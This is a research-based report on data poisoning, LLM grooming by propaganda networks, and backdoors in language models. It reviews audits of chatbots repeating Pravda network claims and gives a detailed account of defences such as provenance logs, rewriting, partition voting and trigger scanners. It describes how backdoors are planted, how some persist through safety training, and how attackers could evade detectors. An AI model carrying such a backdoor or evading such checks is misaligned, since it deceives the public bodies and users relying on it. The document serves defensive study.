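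Some activists have been just as open about their aims. In 2026 they were publishing false text for AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. The text still has to get through developers' filters, which removed about 95% of the pages in Graf and colleagues' test. Chinese officials have also warned about poisoned AI answers, but a warning isn't evidence of an attack.

### The Pravda network and the 33% figure

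Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the Pravda network in February 2024 and linked it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network's sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, with no original content. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. One of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month.

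Those figures come from *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the report that made the network famous. NewsGuard, the company that published it, rates news sites and argues that so much text for so few readers must be aimed at machines. Others call this tactic "LLM (large language model) grooming". NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

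The operators' intent is probable but not proved. Dougan's remark shows that at least one propagandist had the idea, but NewsGuard does not show that he runs the network. The operators may also want to reach people through search engines, or may simply be publishing many articles to impress whoever pays them.

In its audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, such as the claim that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social media app. It prompted each chatbot about each claim in three ways: asking about it neutrally ("innocent"), assuming it was true ("leading"), and trying to produce misinformation ("malign"), sometimes with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 151 (33.6%) repeated the false claim, 217 debunked it and 82 did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles containing false claims.

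The 33.6% figure combines all three kinds of prompt, so it does not show how often an ordinary user would be misled. NewsGuard's examples show that the bad answers did not come only from the malign prompts, which made up a third of the total and could in principle have accounted for nearly all of them. When its analysts asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots presented the claim, which came from a staged video, as fact.

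One of those four chatbots cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its report. A developer is unlikely to have collected that article, trained a model on it and released the model in that time. The chatbot must have found it by searching the web, which makes this a case of input corruption. NewsGuard describes the network's target as "retrieved data", although it also discusses training.

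### The reply: 5%, and data voids

Academic researchers soon retested the claim and got a much lower figure. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on a single day in April 2025. They ran four separate copies of each chatbot in each of two cities, Manchester and Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 supported a false claim.

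| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10, with no separate results published | 4, with separate results |
| Prompts | 15 claims, each in three styles | 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure claims |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
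| Answers that linked to Pravda | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The two studies' figures for how often chatbots repeated false claims differ nearly sevenfold, but their figures for how often chatbots linked to the network differ much less. Much of the dispute is therefore about prompts and coding. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They published their own materials, so other researchers can check their coding.

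Three of the four chatbots in their study gave nearly the same verdict each time they received the same prompt, so the 416 answers contain much less information than answers to 416 different questions would. The results also varied widely between chatbots. Gemini supported a false claim in 13.5% of its answers. Copilot gave almost all of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda, which would be about a third of its 104 answers if it gave all 34. The average of 8% across the four chatbots would therefore have been a poor guide for a council whose staff used Copilot at the time.

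Only four of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda used the link to support a false claim. Most of the others described the claim as unverified or connected it to disinformation, but about a third of the answers presented the network as one source among "conflicting reports", which gives a propaganda site more credit than it deserves.

All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow prompts, many about details that only Pravda had covered, and none in answers to the three broad prompts about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause was a data void, a subject with so few reliable sources that unreliable ones dominate the search results. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links should have appeared across all kinds of prompt. But the comparison includes only three broad prompts, so the evidence is limited.

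Attackers can also create a data void by inventing an event, because reliable outlets have no reason to write about it until somebody asks them to debunk it. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, describes a story from January 2025 that a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike while training Ukrainians. Denmark's military said it had no F-16 instructor of that name, but several chatbots repeated the story anyway.

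Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could exploit data voids deliberately, but doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes everything from its sources instead of choosing neglected subjects. That is a fair point about its methods, but a network that republishes everything will fill many of these voids anyway. Data voids explain where the propaganda appears in answers, and grooming may explain why somebody put so much of it online, so the two explanations are compatible.

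Sadeghi, who works for NewsGuard, reports that in a May 2025 audit some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated the same false claims from other Russian propaganda sources. This complicates the case against Pravda, because the network copies its articles and a chatbot that repeats one of its claims may have learned it elsewhere. NewsGuard sells data for filtering such claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, although that does not make its figures wrong.

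Neither study can show whether the network has changed what any model learned in training. That matters to a government whose assistant searches only official websites. Such an assistant would not retrieve Pravda's pages, so the network could influence it only through the underlying model's training data.

### Why later audits disagree

Later studies suggest that Pravda is a small part of the problem. In *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Of 300 answers, 18% cited sources tied to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda. The chatbots cited Russian state-tied sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, compared with 24% of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

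In the largest test so far, few chatbot answers agreed with the Kremlin. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe a study that used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine. Five leading models gave nearly 90,000 answers. When a question was about a Kremlin narrative, fewer than 10% of answers matched that narrative, and the share was lower for ordinary questions. The researchers attribute earlier alarm mainly to small samples. NewsGuard's later work also looks less alarming than its first audit. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports a joint test by NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR in which chatbots mostly debunked foreign falsehoods, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

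Other audits from the same year found far higher rates because they tested chatbots on their weakest subjects. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on subjects chosen because they had little mainstream coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on a study by the think tank Demos in which about one in six of 3,000 answers supported claims from a propaganda outfit under EU sanctions.

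These results are compatible, because a model can be right about the war in general and wrong about an alleged purchase by one Ukrainian official. A public body should therefore be wary of any single percentage and consider which questions its own users are likely to ask. A local office that deals with little-known rules or places may encounter data voids every day, even if no propagandist is interested in them.

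The language of an answer can affect which sources an AI assistant cites more than the subject does. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, examined 18,263 answers from four assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Pravda accounted for only 1% of these citations. Most led to openly Russian state media and institutions, although the assistants rarely identified them as such.

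The Latvian results also count against data voids as a general explanation, because the assistants cited hostile sources most often on well-documented subjects. The rate did not rise before the election, so the researchers attribute it mainly to how the assistants choose sources, not to a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual, so citing a hostile source did not usually mean repeating its falsehoods. But a ministry that tested its assistant only in Latvian would have missed most of its Russian-speaking residents' exposure to these sources.

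### What is in the training data?

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched Common Crawl, a public web archive, to find out whether propaganda had reached training data. The lab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a full directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect.

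Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about 2 billion items. Even if one release held all 40,000 Pravda pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it. The pages would still outnumber, by 160 to 1, the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment, a result that DFRLab cites as a reason for concern. But the comparison is misleading, because the backdoor used a trigger that honest text hardly ever contains, whereas Pravda's claims about the war compete with a great deal of honest reporting. Pravda's pages also cover so many subjects that any one claim appears in far fewer than 40,000 of them. The comparison is closer for an invented story that no one else has covered.

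DFRLab then tested whether a model had memorised propaganda. The researchers used the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which predicts text and has not been trained as an assistant. They gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the rest. The model reproduced a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.

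The same test produced nothing from Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites during 2023. Meta, the model's developer, may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, since models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. The test can therefore show that an article was in the training data, but not that it was absent.

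Most of the propaganda from a Chinese operation called Glassbridge stayed out of Common Crawl's archive by accident. The operation's web pages load their text only when a browser runs a script, which Common Crawl's software does not do, so the archive stored the pages without their text. Glassbridge's press releases were on ordinary pages, however, and the model could reproduce one about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary on the Iraq War.

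The audit cannot show what effect Pravda has had on any model. The Llama model's training data ended in December 2023, before Common Crawl had collected many of the network's English pages. DFRLab's prediction that the pages will "almost certainly" skew later models is plausible for obscure subjects, but the audit did not test it. The RT result also does not show that the model would assert the biological weapons claim if a user asked about it, because reciting an article when given its first sentence is a different task from answering a question.

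A developer could find out whether the Pravda network's pages change a model by training the same model twice, once with the pages and once without. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed Pravda's domains before training. This shows that at least one developer took the threat seriously, but not that the pages would have changed the model.

### State propaganda without an attack on AI

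The best evidence that real propaganda changes models comes from China, where the propagandists were apparently not thinking about AI. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 from an app that promotes official ideology. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl, for long passages matching these articles.

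The researchers found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, because other sites had copied the text, so a developer who blocked those domains would still have kept most of the matching documents.

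Commercial models had probably trained on this material too. Waight and colleagues picked 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated news and gave several models the first ten words of each. The models completed the phrase in 3% to almost 10% of cases, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the Chinese web. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the test and found substantially higher rates in newer models.

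The researchers continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect, so the scripted wording seems to matter.

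The evidence for commercial models is less direct, because outsiders cannot retrain them. These models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, models were also more favourable to governments with tighter control of the media when the questions were in those countries' languages. These patterns could have other causes, such as what ordinary people write in each language, and Waight and colleagues rely on their six studies together rather than on any one of them.

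They compare the mechanism to data poisoning but say that it does not require intent, and they believe the influence so far has been unintentional. A foreign ministry that used such a model to summarise Chinese politics could get slanted answers whether or not anyone intended them. An investigator could therefore prove that propaganda entered the training data and changed the answers without proving that anyone had attacked the model.

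### Armies and each other's data

Armed forces have a stronger motive to corrupt data than most propagandists do. Bresnick and Probasco argue in *The Data Is the Target* (2026) that the spread of AI analysis makes corrupting an opponent's data a possible military strategy. The US military uses an AI system called Maven for a range of tasks, including targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran. Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems to support decisions on matters from logistics to cyber operations.

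In 2025 the Lieber Institute, a law of war centre at the US military academy at West Point, published the article *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, which argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' AI systems. The idea has serious supporters, but the article is not evidence that any government has acted on it. A successful secret operation would probably stay out of public records for years.

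An attack aimed at the military could also harm civilian bodies. Another Lieber Institute article, *Poisoned Wells Before The War*, points out that military and civilian users often share datasets. For example, if a hostile state altered shipping records to mislead a navy's model, a customs service's model trained on the same records would learn the same errors.

### What would silence prove?

None of these cases involves a model that a public body trained on its own records. The American police forces' falsified records come closest, but probably few of the officers were thinking about a model when they falsified them. The sabotage by labellers reported in Grosse and colleagues' survey took place at a company.

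Public catalogues of incidents can only partly fill the gap. The AI Incident Database lists Pravda as incident 968, with 27 reports, and describes it as "allegedly" seeding AI models. The number of reports measures how much attention a case received, so an attack that nobody noticed would have none.

Even a complete absence of confirmed cases could mean several things. Suppose that attackers have poisoned N models at public bodies, and that each attack has the same independent chance q of being discovered, recognised as poisoning and made public. The chance that the public has heard of none of them is:

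$$P(\text{silence}) = (1-q)^{N}$$

If q is 50%, five attacks would leave only a 3% chance of silence, so silence would be good evidence that attacks are rare. If q is 5%, five attacks would leave a 77% chance of silence, and it would take 59 attacks to bring that chance below 5%. These values are invented, but they show why the kind of attack matters. Somebody would probably notice a poisoned model that stopped thousands of legitimate payments. A few altered labels would be harder to notice, and in the earlier benefits example they even raised the model's measured accuracy.

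The number of reported attacks also depends on the number of targets. The National Audit Office listed only one machine learning model in use at the Department for Work and Pensions in 2025. If few public bodies train models worth attacking, there will be few attacks even if each would be easy. The lack of reported attacks would then be little evidence of how well those models could withstand one.

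Even a discovered attack might never be recorded as data poisoning. If the benefits office caught its bribed caseworker, prosecutors would probably charge bribery or fraud. The court would need evidence of the payments and the altered files, but it wouldn't need to establish whether a model had already been trained on those files.

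## Can a public body detect poisoning, limit it and repair the damage?

After police arrest a bribed caseworker, the benefits office still has to find the altered labels, work out which versions of the model learned from them and recheck the claims those versions let through. This is routine work if the office kept a history of every change, but close to impossible otherwise. The London delegates thought widely used sources needed less of this care because many people already examine them.

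### Does wide use mean close scrutiny?

The example of Wikipedia partly supports the delegates, because its readers care enough to undo most bad edits quickly. Hardly anyone reads training sets that way. Developers kept downloading the image lists that Carlini and colleagues examined, mostly without checking that the files were unchanged, and state-scripted news remained in CulturaX, an open dataset that anyone could have inspected.

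Security agencies do not rely on wide use as a sign that a dataset is clean either. In their joint guidance, *AI Data Security* (May 2025), the NSA and other agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand warn that "one cannot simply assume that these datasets are clean". They call filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and advise organisations that lack the resources to check crawled web data not to use it.

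The agencies suggest that developers who do use it trust a picture's caption only if the same picture and caption appear together on many different websites. This makes poisoning harder for a lone attacker, who would have to control all those sites. It works much less well against organised propaganda, such as Pravda's articles or Chinese state-scripted news, because the same material appears on many sites and the copies would count as confirmation.

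### Before training: records of origin

A benefits office can start by recording who entered each label, when they entered it and what it replaced. The NSA guidance recommends keeping this history in a database where people can add entries but not alter old ones, and where whoever makes a change signs it digitally. Software checks the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the office stops the training and audits everything.

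This protects against an intruder who edits the files directly. It does not stop a bribed caseworker, whose login and signature are genuine, but it makes the altered labels far easier to find. Suppose that an auditor rechecks 1,000 of the office's 100,000 past claims, chosen at random. The chance that they include at least one of the caseworker's 11 altered claims is:

$$1 - 0.99^{11} \approx 10\%$$

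Suppose the history shows that staff changed 500 labels from "fraudulent" to "legitimate" during the year. If the auditor rechecks 100 of them, the chance of finding at least one of the 11 is about 92%, with a tenth of the work. The caseworker could avoid this check by entering the wrong label in the first place, so the auditor should also recheck some original decisions from each member of staff.

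A history that nobody can erase can be a problem for a body that holds personal data, because the law may require it to delete old records. The agencies accept that some deletion may be necessary. The office then has to decide how much of the history it can keep after deleting the claim itself.

A hash shows whether a file from an outside supplier has changed since the supplier computed the hash. But crawled web pages have no official version to compare with, and they change all the time for legitimate reasons.

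### Filters that look for odd records

An outlier filter removes training records that differ sharply from the rest. It is suited to catching poison that has to be extreme to work, such as the false records in Müller and colleagues' warfarin experiment.

The relabelled benefit claims are a harder case. After the caseworker's changes, 181 of the 200 similar claims are labelled "legitimate" and 19 are labelled "fraudulent". A filter that flags claims labelled differently from their neighbours would pick out those 19, whose labels are all correct. If the office deleted them, the model would learn that this type of claim is never fraudulent, which is a stronger effect than the attacker planned.

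The agencies recommend running such filters before every round of training, and the filters are cheap enough that an office has little reason not to use one. But someone should look at the flagged records before deleting them, and if many of the flags fall in one type of claim, the office should find out why.

### Rewriting the training text

A developer can try to remove poison from text data without finding it first. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite every example in a fine-tuning dataset before training. To guide each rewrite, software gave the model similar examples from a collection the researchers trusted. Rewriting often removed odd phrases that served as triggers, and it turned harmful answers into harmless ones.

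They tested this on four open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of backdoor, each of which made a model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rate for each defence. The last column gives the total extra time for rewriting, training and testing, measured on one model and one attack.

| Defence | Attack success rate (%) | Extra run time (%) |
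|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | – |
| Rewriting with trusted examples | 30.7 | 38.5 |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2 | 14 |
| CleanGen, which filters the model's words as it answers | 49.0 | 619 |
| CROW, which changes the training method | 68.6 | 95.5 |

The difference in computing time is larger than the last column suggests, because a developer does the rewriting only once, while CleanGen slows down every answer the model gives. In this test it made answering almost a hundred times slower, which is too slow for a council's public chatbot.

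Rewriting still left nearly a third of the attacks working on average, and 45% of them on the largest model. The planted answers were also openly harmful, which made them easier for the rewriting model to recognise. A false statement about who qualifies for help with rent would look like any other sentence, and might survive rewriting as often as the planted opinions in Graf and colleagues' test did. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a slant that survived 11 kinds of filtering and rewriting, although every fine-tuning example in their main tests was poisoned.

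Rewriting therefore suits an office that fine-tunes a model on its own letters and wants to remove crude backdoors. The office would have to check that the rewritten letters still state the rules correctly. Rewriting does not help with a table of claims, which has no wording to change.

### During training: splitting the data and voting

Unlike filters and rewriting, a voting scheme gives a guarantee, within limits. In the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list work by Levine and Feizi (2021) among the defences that act during training. In Levine and Feizi's approach, the developer divides the training records into separate groups, trains one model on each group and has the models vote on every new case.

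Suppose the benefits office divides its claims among 50 models according to claim number, so that each claim belongs to exactly one group. A false record can then corrupt only one model, and changes at most one vote. If the honest result would have been v₁ votes for one answer and v₂ for the other, r false records cannot change the outcome as long as:

$$r < \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2}$$

If 35 models vote to check a claim and 15 vote to pay it, removing the majority for a check takes at least 10 false records. Nine can change at most nine votes, which leaves 26 to 24 in favour of a check, while 10 could produce a tie at 25 each. The bribed caseworker's 11 altered labels could reverse the decision, 24 to 26, but only if each fell in a different group and changed its model's vote.

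The guarantee holds however clever the attacker is, and the office does not need to know which records are false. But each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data, so the office's 200 claims of the type in question would give each model about four, too few to tell a fraud rate of 15% from one of 5%. The split would be more practical for a body with millions of records.

Protection against many false records soon becomes impractical. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250. To guarantee an answer against that many, a developer would need more than 500 models, even if they all voted the same way. Pretraining 500 large language models is infeasible, and each would be trained on less than 0.2% of the text. The benefits office might be able to train 500 small models cheaply, but most of them would have no claims of the vulnerable type in their training data.

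An office could get more protection from fewer models if it divided the training records by who entered them. If it had 40 caseworkers and trained one model on each caseworker's claims, a corrupt caseworker could change only one vote, however many labels they altered. However, each model would learn one person's habits, and if caseworkers specialise, some models would have to vote on types of claim that were missing from their training data.

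The agencies' guidance also recommends combining several models because poison may affect only some of them. That is true only if the models learn from different data. Fifty models trained on the same 100,000 claims would all learn from the same 11 false labels.

The agencies also suggest adding more clean data until the model "forgets" the poison, provided that there are few poisoned examples. This helps against ordinary false labels but, judging by Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, does little against a backdoor.

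### After training: searching the model

A public body that downloads a finished model cannot filter or divide the training data because it has never seen it. It can only examine the model, and ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors because they seldom contain the trigger. Some backdoors persist through later safety training, so a supplier's safety work does not guarantee that the model is free of them.

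*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for backdoors that the team built at Microsoft. It can be used without knowing the trigger or what the backdoor does, because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue the text, under 510 different settings. A backdoored model will often produce pieces of those examples, including the trigger.

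The scanner then collects the strings that keep recurring and measures how each one affects the model when added to a few ordinary questions. When a string is a real trigger, the model tends to process it almost separately from the rest of the question, use a much less varied choice of words, and give a different answer from the one it would otherwise have given. The scanner runs a final test on more questions with the ten strings that show these signs most strongly, and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

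The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that had learned to give a fixed reply, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, but this matters less because each alarm comes with a string that an investigator can test. On a harder task, in which the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in five of six models.

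The detection rate needs more caution because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same planted reply. The researchers had made all but two of the models, and the largest had 14 billion parameters. The scanner often relies on a model responding to near-misses of its trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore these, or use a trigger that depends on context. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner also needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that a public body uses through an online service.

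Results are less encouraging on larger collections of backdoors. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and tested four ways of finding the trigger. Three of them adjusted a piece of text step by step to make the model misbehave. These three never found the planted trigger, only other text that got round the model's safeguards.

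Hughes and colleagues tested candidate triggers one by one, each on about 150 prompts, and found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked. But they had included the trigger in the list of candidates, among about 24,000 random words and pieces of words. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could test a model's whole vocabulary if the trigger were a single word. If it were two words, the same 24,000 candidates would make 576 million ordered pairs to test.

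The researchers noticed that many poisoned models had become easy to manipulate in general. A buyer therefore has a reason to reject a model whose safeguards are unusually easy to bypass, even without finding a trigger.

Other methods examine the model's internals. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger from the parameters, without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The two models used were tiny by current standards, with roughly 360 million parameters each, and an attacker who knew the detection rule could train a model to evade it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produced phrases close in meaning to the triggers of two published backdoors. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, so an auditor would have had a hint but no proof.

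A defender may be able to detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites controlled tests in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to detect almost perfectly when a backdoor was about to act. Halloran and Bhatt cite later work in which this kind of detection proved fragile and depended heavily on the poison rate.

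### Poison that has no trigger

None of the trigger searches would help against a model that inserts an attacker's message whenever it does one kind of work, such as writing summaries. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) audited models for this in *Localize-and-Detect*. In their experiments, the attacker added 10 to 50 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones to make the fine-tuned model insert a chosen name or sentence whenever it did a particular task.

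The auditor needs the fine-tuned model, the base model it came from and a checklist of tasks, which here had 141 entries. Software compares the probabilities that the two models give to possible next words on each task, and picks the three tasks where the probabilities differ most. Fine-tuning on honest data also changes these probabilities, so a second stage collects 90 written answers from each model on each of the three tasks. It raises an alarm if some wording appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

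The audit named the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models. About half of the attacks had largely failed, with the planted content in fewer than 60% of answers. Of the 53 attacks that reached 60%, the audit caught 45. It flagged one of 30 clean models. The first stage was essential, because running the second stage on all 141 tasks flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

When Sun and colleagues removed the attacked task from the audit's checklist, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed as clean. A benefits office that relied on a general-purpose checklist could miss an attack on its letters about rent, so it should add its own tasks. The audit also found less when the honest training data was more varied. It identified the attacked task in eight of 12 models when there were 20 honest tasks, but in at most two of 12 when there were 40 or 100. Lengthening the shortlist to ten tasks brought the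 number back to eight but took about three times the computation.

Unlike Microsoft's scanner, this audit can work through an online service. It needs the probabilities of the five most likely next words, which many services reveal. The supplier must also give access to the base model. The audit would suit a council that pays a contractor to fine-tune an open-weight model. It can't find poison in the base model, because the fine-tuned model would contain it too.

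### Repairing the damage

A retrieval system is the quickest to repair. The office blocks the bad page or the whole website, rebuilds the index and asks the affected questions again. If it logged which passages went into each answer, it can also write to the people who received a wrong answer.

A scoring model takes longer to repair. The office can switch back to the last version from before the false records arrived, if it kept that version and the history shows when they arrived. It then corrects the labels and retrains. An office that used the voting scheme would have to retrain only the models whose groups contained false records. Retraining a small model like this takes little computing, and most of the effort goes into reviewing past decisions. If 200 claims of the vulnerable type passed without a check before anyone noticed, about 30 of them would be fraudulent, and staff would have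 to check all 200 to find them.

A poisoned base model is the hardest to repair, because the public body has neither the training data nor the computers to retrain it. It has to depend on the supplier or change models. Researchers are looking for ways to remove a backdoor without retraining the model from scratch. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a specialised form of training that weakened backdoors in the tested models even though the defenders did not know the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a way to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which defenders can use to remove the backdoor behaviour.

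It is hard to know whether such a repair has worked. Investigators who have the trigger can check that it no longer has any effect, but they cannot test for a second trigger they don't know about. A benefits office might accept that risk for a tool that drafts letters, because staff read the drafts, but a body whose agent can make payments would do better to replace the model.

### What a body that rents its model can do

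Most public bodies will use a language model through an online service, with no access to its training data or parameters. They can still collect evidence about its behaviour.

The most useful evidence comes from a body's own test cases. A benefits office might write 500 questions with known answers about its rules, in every language its claimants use, and run them whenever the supplier changes the model. It should keep the questions private, because a supplier who saw them could train the model on them. If the number of wrong answers jumps after an update, the office can go back to the old version or stop using the tool while it finds out why. The test can catch false or slanted answers on the subjects it covers, but it will not find a backdoor.

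Staff can save reading time by running the same questions on a second supplier's model and concentrating on the answers that differ. The comparison fails when both models have learned the same falsehood, which is quite likely if both suppliers trained on the same web archive. For contested subjects, an office still needs answers written by its own specialists.

A log should record the model version, the standing instructions, the input, any retrieved passages and the output. Without this record, a public body could not explain a sudden change like the one in America.gov's answers about the 2020 election.

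The agencies argue that a slow decline in a model's performance is more likely to come from changes in the world, and a sudden one from an attack. That is reasonable for an attack meant to disrupt the whole system, but this test would not have caught the bribed caseworker, whose 11 labels slightly raised the model's measured accuracy.

Human review and appeals mainly catch errors that harm claimants. If a poisoned model wrongly marks a claimant as suspicious, a caseworker checks the claim, and the claimant can appeal if the caseworker also gets it wrong. But no caseworker sees a fraudulent claim that the model lets through, and the fraudster has no reason to appeal. Reviewing flagged cases therefore won't reveal an attack meant to get false claims paid.

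The office therefore has to check some claims that the model rates as safe. A random control group, like the one the Department for Work and Pensions uses for Universal Credit advances, would quickly show that a model had stopped working altogether, but it is much less likely to reveal a narrow attack. If an office checked a random 5% of claims, it would examine about ten of the 200 vulnerable ones and find one or two frauds. It could easily find that many even if the true fraud rate were below its 10% threshold, so it would need several years of checks or a larger sample of that type of claim.

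### Which rules are binding?

Most of the official texts on poisoned data are advice. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Text | Status | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from NSA and its partners, May 2025 | Advice | Organisations that use AI systems, including US agencies |
| UK code of practice on AI cyber security, January 2025 | Voluntary | Developers and operators of AI systems |
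| ETSI standard based on the UK code | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | Developers and operators of AI systems |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Binding, but not yet in application | Providers of high-risk AI systems |

*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, only "encouraged" federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the joint guidance. The guidance deals mostly with buying. It advises customers to ask a model's developer for assurances about the data it used, to consider requiring formal certification that the model is free from known compromised data, and to be cautious with any model that lacks these assurances.

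Because a certificate covers only "known" poison, a developer who never searched for any can honestly sign it. A public body would learn more by asking what the developer searched for and what it found. The agencies also want developers to show test results for their filters. A public body can make any of this advice binding by writing it into a contract, although a small council has little bargaining power with a large AI company.

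Under the UK code, developers should document where they obtained public training data, because poisoning may be discovered only after training, if at all. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a standard that buyers in other countries can also cite. Neither document creates a penalty for developers who ignore it. Data protection law does require British public bodies to keep personal data accurate and secure, and this covers a caseworker's false label whether or not a model is trained on it.

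Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. A public body that develops such a system for its own use counts as the provider, so it would have to meet these requirements itself.

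The duty does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a guide to the timetable updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses such as benefits will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers postponed the dates in 2026, partly because the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards. By October 2026 these bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

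The missing standards matter because Article 15 sets a goal without specifying a method. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Until a standard on security exists, a benefits office in an EU country must judge for itself whether its change history, filters and tests are enough. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act's real problem is that it demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the postponement only allowed more time without fixing this. On data poisoning, at least, a delay has some justification, since no existing test could show a regulator that a large model is free of backdoors.
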